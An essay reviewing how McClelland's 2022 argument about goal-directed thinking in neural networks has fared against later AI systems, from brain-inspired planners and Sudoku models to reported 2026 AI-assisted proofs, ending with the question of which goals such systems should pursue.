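In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023), Mondal, Webb and Momennejad respond with a planner inspired by research on the brain. It consists of several copies of a language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, each with its own instructions. One copy proposes a subgoal and another proposes moves. Others reject illegal moves, predict the position after a move, estimate its distance from the goal, and check whether the goal has been reached.

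They tested the planner on a disguised version of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the planner solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 did when asked directly for a solution. It proposed no illegal moves, even with four disks, where the other methods solved almost none of the problems. The planner is a new macrostructure in the sense that it organizes the parts of a system differently, but every part is still a transformer. A reasoning model now does much of the same work in a single stream of text.

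Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, go further and change the network itself. Their designs pass only the relations between objects to the part that reasons. In the sequences "dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane", the first and third objects match and the second differs, so the reasoning part receives the same input for both. Ordinary attention compares items and then passes on a blend of their contents. One of the new designs also compares items, but it passes on separate lists of numbers that hold no information about what the items look like.

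That design learned simple patterns from as few as four examples, while standard networks needed thousands. When researchers withheld 95 of 100 objects during training, it handled the new objects well, and the other designs they tested, including a transformer, did not. Nam and McClelland's Sudoku network failed at the same kind of generalization when new digits took over the critical roles. These results are a good reason to build structure into networks meant to learn from as little experience as people do. They are less relevant to goals, since nothing in the design represents a goal or checks progress toward it.

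*Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) describes a new architecture, a transformer that can reorder its own layers as it runs. After training on 20 million worked Sudoku solutions, it could solve puzzles with close to 100% accuracy using whichever of five strategies the user requested. One of the five is the technique that Nam and McClelland taught people with a single tutorial puzzle. But the user picks the strategy, so this is mainly behavior that varies with a stated goal. Sudoku also doesn't seem to require this design. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a transformer trained on the solving steps of 2.7 million puzzles completed 97.5% of new grids correctly.

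McClelland's hunch has therefore held up less well than his proposal about learning, at least for problems of this size. Networks acquired explicit checking, subgoals and repeated attempts mostly through training. Added structure still helps, but often as a tool outside the network. In *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026) gave GPT-5.5 pictures of 200 Sudoku puzzles. It solved 22.5% when they told it only whether its entries were valid, and 36.5% when a logic program identified a smallest set of entries to reject. The logic program could solve every puzzle within seconds once it had the digits.

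### Do the models solve puzzles as people do?

McClelland wanted networks to learn human-like ways of using the tools of thought, and a correct grid is weak evidence that they have. Li and colleagues, who used the Lego spaceship, compared written solutions from 15 language models with recordings of people thinking aloud about the same 30 problems. They looked for 28 elements of reasoning, including goal management, evaluation and verification. Every element people used also appeared in the models' solutions, and most appeared more often there. People may have left well-practised steps unspoken, so the higher counts don't show the models reasoned more thoroughly.

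Models most often began constructing a solution before setting out what the problem involved. Successful solutions, by both people and models, tended to start by identifying the relevant features and constraints, which is the first item in McClelland's definition. When people went wrong, their reasoning usually became less coherent, but the models' wrong solutions still read smoothly. Instructions to follow the order found in successful solutions raised the strongest models' accuracy on loosely defined problems by 9.7 percentage points but made weaker models worse. The strong models apparently had abilities they did not use unprompted. This looks like a problem of control, although a few lines of instruction reduced it.

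*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compares which answers people and models choose when a puzzle has three to eight correct ones. In the main experiment, 104 people took part, and three models answered each of 100 puzzles 100 times. On a scale where 0 means always giving the same answer and 1 means spreading choices evenly, people averaged 0.82 and the models between 0.29 and 0.48. In the Sudoku task, which asked for one legal placement of a digit, people scored 0.91 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.02. People took longest on arithmetic puzzles, but the models wrote the least reasoning for those and the most for mazes. Mirroring a board changed the models' choices considerably.

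The difference in variety is hard to interpret because the human figure comes from many people who each answered once, while the model figures come from one model answering many times. A single person who solved the same puzzle 100 times might be very repetitive too. The results on difficulty and mirrored boards avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that the models work differently from people.

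A model may also skip human-style deduction. *SAT-RL* (2026), which describes training language models to use logic solvers, includes a star-battle puzzle, which resembles two-not-touch but has one star in each row and column. The model wrote the rules as a logical formula, ran a solver, found a mistake in its formula and corrected it. It represented the constraints more explicitly than most people with a pencil would, and in a form that a programmer could read and reuse. But it didn't need dots or a rule about regions, because the solver searched for the solution.

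## The article's reception and its claims tested by later AI

Few researchers seem to have engaged with the 2022 article directly, and McClelland's own circle has used it most. Nam and McClelland, who ran the Sudoku experiment, cite it for two ideas. The first is their suspicion that schooling and cognitive control strengthen each other. Cognitive control is the ability to manage several demands in the service of a goal, and it may help people learn, use and even invent formal systems. In the 2022 article, McClelland discussed education and control as separate things that networks lacked, and did not connect them.

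The second idea is that researchers should build models that are "intrinsically goal directed". In 2024 Nam and McClelland thought this might take new architectures as well as better training, as McClelland had already suspected. They also argued that even high scores on a large set of test questions do not adequately measure a machine's intelligence, because researchers need to know how it reaches its answers. This matters for the AI results of 2026 because they consist mostly of answers, not accounts of how the systems reached them.

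*AI for Mathematics* (Zhang, Collins and colleagues, 2023), an independent paper, cites the article twice in passing. One citation supports a remark about the achievements of human mathematicians, and the other, alongside three more works, supports the claim that mathematicians invent new goals, problems and concepts as well as plan for existing goals. Zhang and colleagues also make a complaint about language models similar to McClelland's. They write that a model is optimized for a fixed objective and then is used to make a good prediction about whatever problem it receives, whereas a student with a hard problem might look up a definition, try an example, split the problem into cases or ask someone.

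Tenenbaum, who wants to combine language with probabilistic programs, is one of the paper's four authors. The paper differs from McClelland on where mathematical ability comes from. It describes two evolved core number systems, one exact and one approximate, which seems to conflict with McClelland's premise that exact number is a cultural invention. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this disagreement. It may not be a full contradiction, because psychologists usually credit the exact system with only three or four objects, so cultures could still have had to invent counting to 20.

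*From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) does not list McClelland's 2022 article among its references, though it lists at least five other works that he wrote or edited. It would have been a natural place for a response, since Jacob Russin also led the paper on the prefrontal cortex that McClelland relied on. The 2024 paper reviews how networks might learn to combine familiar ideas in new ways. It emphasizes building helpful structure into the architecture and training on many tasks so that the network learns how to learn. McClelland had proposed two rather similar routes for goal-directed thinking.

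Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal. This may be partly because OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks after the article went online, and people began arguing about what language models could already do. The article is also hard to rebut because its argument is hedged and it reports no experiment that others could try to replicate.

### Three famous problems

McClelland wrote that the achievements of Newton, Darwin and Rumelhart were "certainly beyond the reach" of the AI systems of the day. Later systems can't refute this claim, because it was about the systems of 2022. He also called building networks with such abilities a challenge for the next 25 years, which sets a horizon of about 2047 but is not quite a forecast. A more useful question is how much of a pioneer's job AI was doing by late 2026. That depends on who chose each problem and who organized the work, as well as on who found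 the answer.

The Jacobian conjecture, which was disproved in July 2026, is about polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. For example, the formulas *u* = *x* + *y*² and *v* = *y* turn (1, 2) into (5, 2), and the polynomials *y* = *v* and *x* = *u* − *v*² undo them. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such formulas stretch or shrink areas near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, other polynomials can undo the formulas whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, so a single counterexample is enough to disprove it.

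According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, who works at Harvard and at the AI company Anthropic. Alpöge gave it to Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5, which found a counterexample, and several independent mathematicians verified the disproof. People chose the problem, which left the model little to organize. A counterexample suits this way of working because anyone can check it with algebra, regardless of how the model found it.

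The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth under the equations for fluids such as water and air. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Under the official rules, one acceptable answer is an example of a flow that breaks down under a smooth outside force. On 8 September, OpenAI published such an example, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed. OpenAI chose the problem, which the Clay Institute had already made famous, and its AI agents did the mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of these agents, copies of a model that work on a task with some independence, found the solution in 88 hours.

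OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about who chose the method. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, people made one of the project's most important decisions, so the 88 hours do not include all the time it took. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge, also relying heavily on AI, announced a stronger solution on 20 November that needs no outside force.

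On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the standard estimate of how many prime numbers lie below a given number can never grow much faster than the square root of that number. For a million, the square root is 1,000, and the estimate is about 130 higher than the actual count of 78,498.

Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In this collaboration, he chose the problem and steered months of repeated work. Of the three results, it is the closest to the long effort McClelland described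 and the one in which a human expert's part in the discovery is clearest.

### A proof that nobody has explained

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, the language DeepMind used for its 2024 Olympiad proofs. After a day of checking, the maintainers of Lean's shared mathematics library certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

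No ordinary paper accompanies the code. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Torres points out that the checks establish the result without explaining the proof. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it.

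This is a gap by McClelland's definition, which includes explaining one's rules and subgoals to others. Zhang and colleagues had also listed the search for deeper explanations among the things mathematicians do that benchmarks miss. Number theorists have had the proof for only two weeks, and its ideas may still turn out to be explicable. But so far the proof falls short of the kind of explanation Newton and Darwin are famous for.

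### Organizing the effort

AI has also taken over much of the organizing that McClelland still assigned to human designers in 2022. Early in August 2026, a small team at Anthropic asked Claude to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Claude agents worked in parallel for eleven days, writing the intermediate statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. The humans occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

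Nearly everything in McClelland's account of goal-directed thinking is visible here, including subgoals that took days to reach. But the agents had two advantages over someone proving the theorem for the first time. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, so they were working on a theorem already known to be provable and could use the mathematics behind his proof. People had also built the harness, the software that coordinates the agents, from a platform developed at Columbia University. Some of the organization therefore came from outside the network, as it did in the brain-inspired planner that Mondal and colleagues built from copies of GPT-4.

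Other projects needed less help. Torres summarizes Kakaes, who contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. When one prompt is enough, a person still has to write it, but nobody has to break the problem into parts or decide what to try after a failure.

The scale of these efforts may also change what good organization means. The Navier–Stokes run adds up to about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work for one agent. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that human limits might be an advantage, because people with little time have to judge which problems are worth pursuing, and mathematicians mostly avoid those that seem out of reach. A company with 10,000 agents can tolerate more wrong choices, so its systems could become very productive without acquiring much of the judgment that people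 develop when their time is limited.

### Choosing the problem

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of that judgment by comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the test was about choosing experiments rather than programming them. Compared with the best expert attempt at each task, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

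Choosing a good experiment requires some sense of what is worth finding out. But TasteVal supplies the task, so the model only has to decide how to make progress on it, whereas Darwin first had to find his own question. How far the result counts toward McClelland's standard therefore depends on whether pioneers and ordinary problem-solvers use the same abilities, as he assumes.

A result about the Riemann zeta function comes closer to problem-finding. In the summer of 2026, someone asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which is about this function. Claude failed, but according to Anthropic, the attempt unintentionally produced a different new result. Claude volunteered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. The paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the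 investigation. It also credits two Anthropic mathematicians with putting the result in context and taking responsibility for its communication.

McClelland's definition includes an "untapped opportunity" as well as an unsolved problem, and a by-product worth publishing is a modest example of such an opportunity. Mathematicians often fail to solve a famous problem but get a paper out of the attempt. But Sumner had chosen the subject and was guiding the work, so it is hard to tell how much of the new direction came from the model. A clearer case would be a question that an AI system raised without being pointed at the topic, and that other researchers then found worth pursuing. There seems to be no clear example from 2026, although a question can take years to prove fruitful.

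People can easily apply this standard more strictly to machines than to humans. McClelland's pioneers, Newton and Rumelhart, did not find their problems alone. Edmond Halley asked Newton in 1684 what path a planet would follow if the sun's pull weakened with the square of the distance, a question Halley had already discussed with Robert Hooke and Christopher Wren. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a well-known book on the limits of simple neural networks in 1969, long before Rumelhart took up the problem. Newton and Rumelhart saw that a known difficulty mattered and that they might be able to resolve it. In the Jacobian case, Mathew and Alpöge made that judgment. A fair test would let models and experts each choose from the same long list of open questions, with limited time, and then compare the results of their choices.

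### Which goals a machine should have

McClelland's later statements focus more on how people and machines learn than on discovery. In the talk *Capturing Intelligence in Brains and Machines*, he acknowledges that AI systems based on his group's ideas are in some ways "pretty smart". He adds that the models of cognitive neuroscience can seem powerful but are still incomplete and may remain so. In 2025 he and Gaurav Suri published *The Emergent Mind*, a book about how intelligence arises in people and machines. That November he said that people learn "far more efficiently than our machines do".

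The proofs of 2026 are consistent with this remark. A language model is trained on far more mathematics than any mathematician could read, while most of the people who learned the Sudoku technique needed very little practice. But the proofs suggest that efficient learning matters less for discovery than one might have thought. AI systems have solved problems at the frontier of mathematics, which should be especially hard for systems that need a great deal of data because, as Zhang and colleagues observed, little text exists on the most advanced topics. Perhaps these systems can make up for slow learning with broad training and long searches.

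McClelland's 2022 article treats goal-directedness as an ability that researchers should build, but never asks which goals a system with that ability should have. Later AI systems make that question more pressing. His examples give him little reason to ask it, since baking cookies, solving a puzzle and proving a theorem are all harmless, and in each case somebody specifies the goal and the constraints. But the same ability would serve a harmful goal equally well, and his definition doesn't distinguish harmful goals from harmless ones.

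This omission matters more for finding problems than for solving them. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem received their goal in one line, so they didn't have to judge whether it was worth pursuing. A system that picks its own problems has to prefer some to others, and McClelland doesn't discuss where those preferences would come from. In people, they come partly from motivation. Zhang and colleagues argue that people explain things to themselves because they want to understand, and that a language model prompted to explain its steps is not doing the same thing. Nam and McClelland's 2024 phrase "intrinsically goal directed" makes the gap more noticeable, because a system's users may not have chosen a goal that is intrinsic to it.

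McClelland came closer to the question in his *Ex Machina* essay, where the imaginary student, Dana, has an adviser who also has a say in what is worth doing. The 2022 article has no adviser, and its nearest equivalent is a remark that people often discuss their goals and constraints with one another. McClelland offers this as a description of how people think, not as a safeguard.
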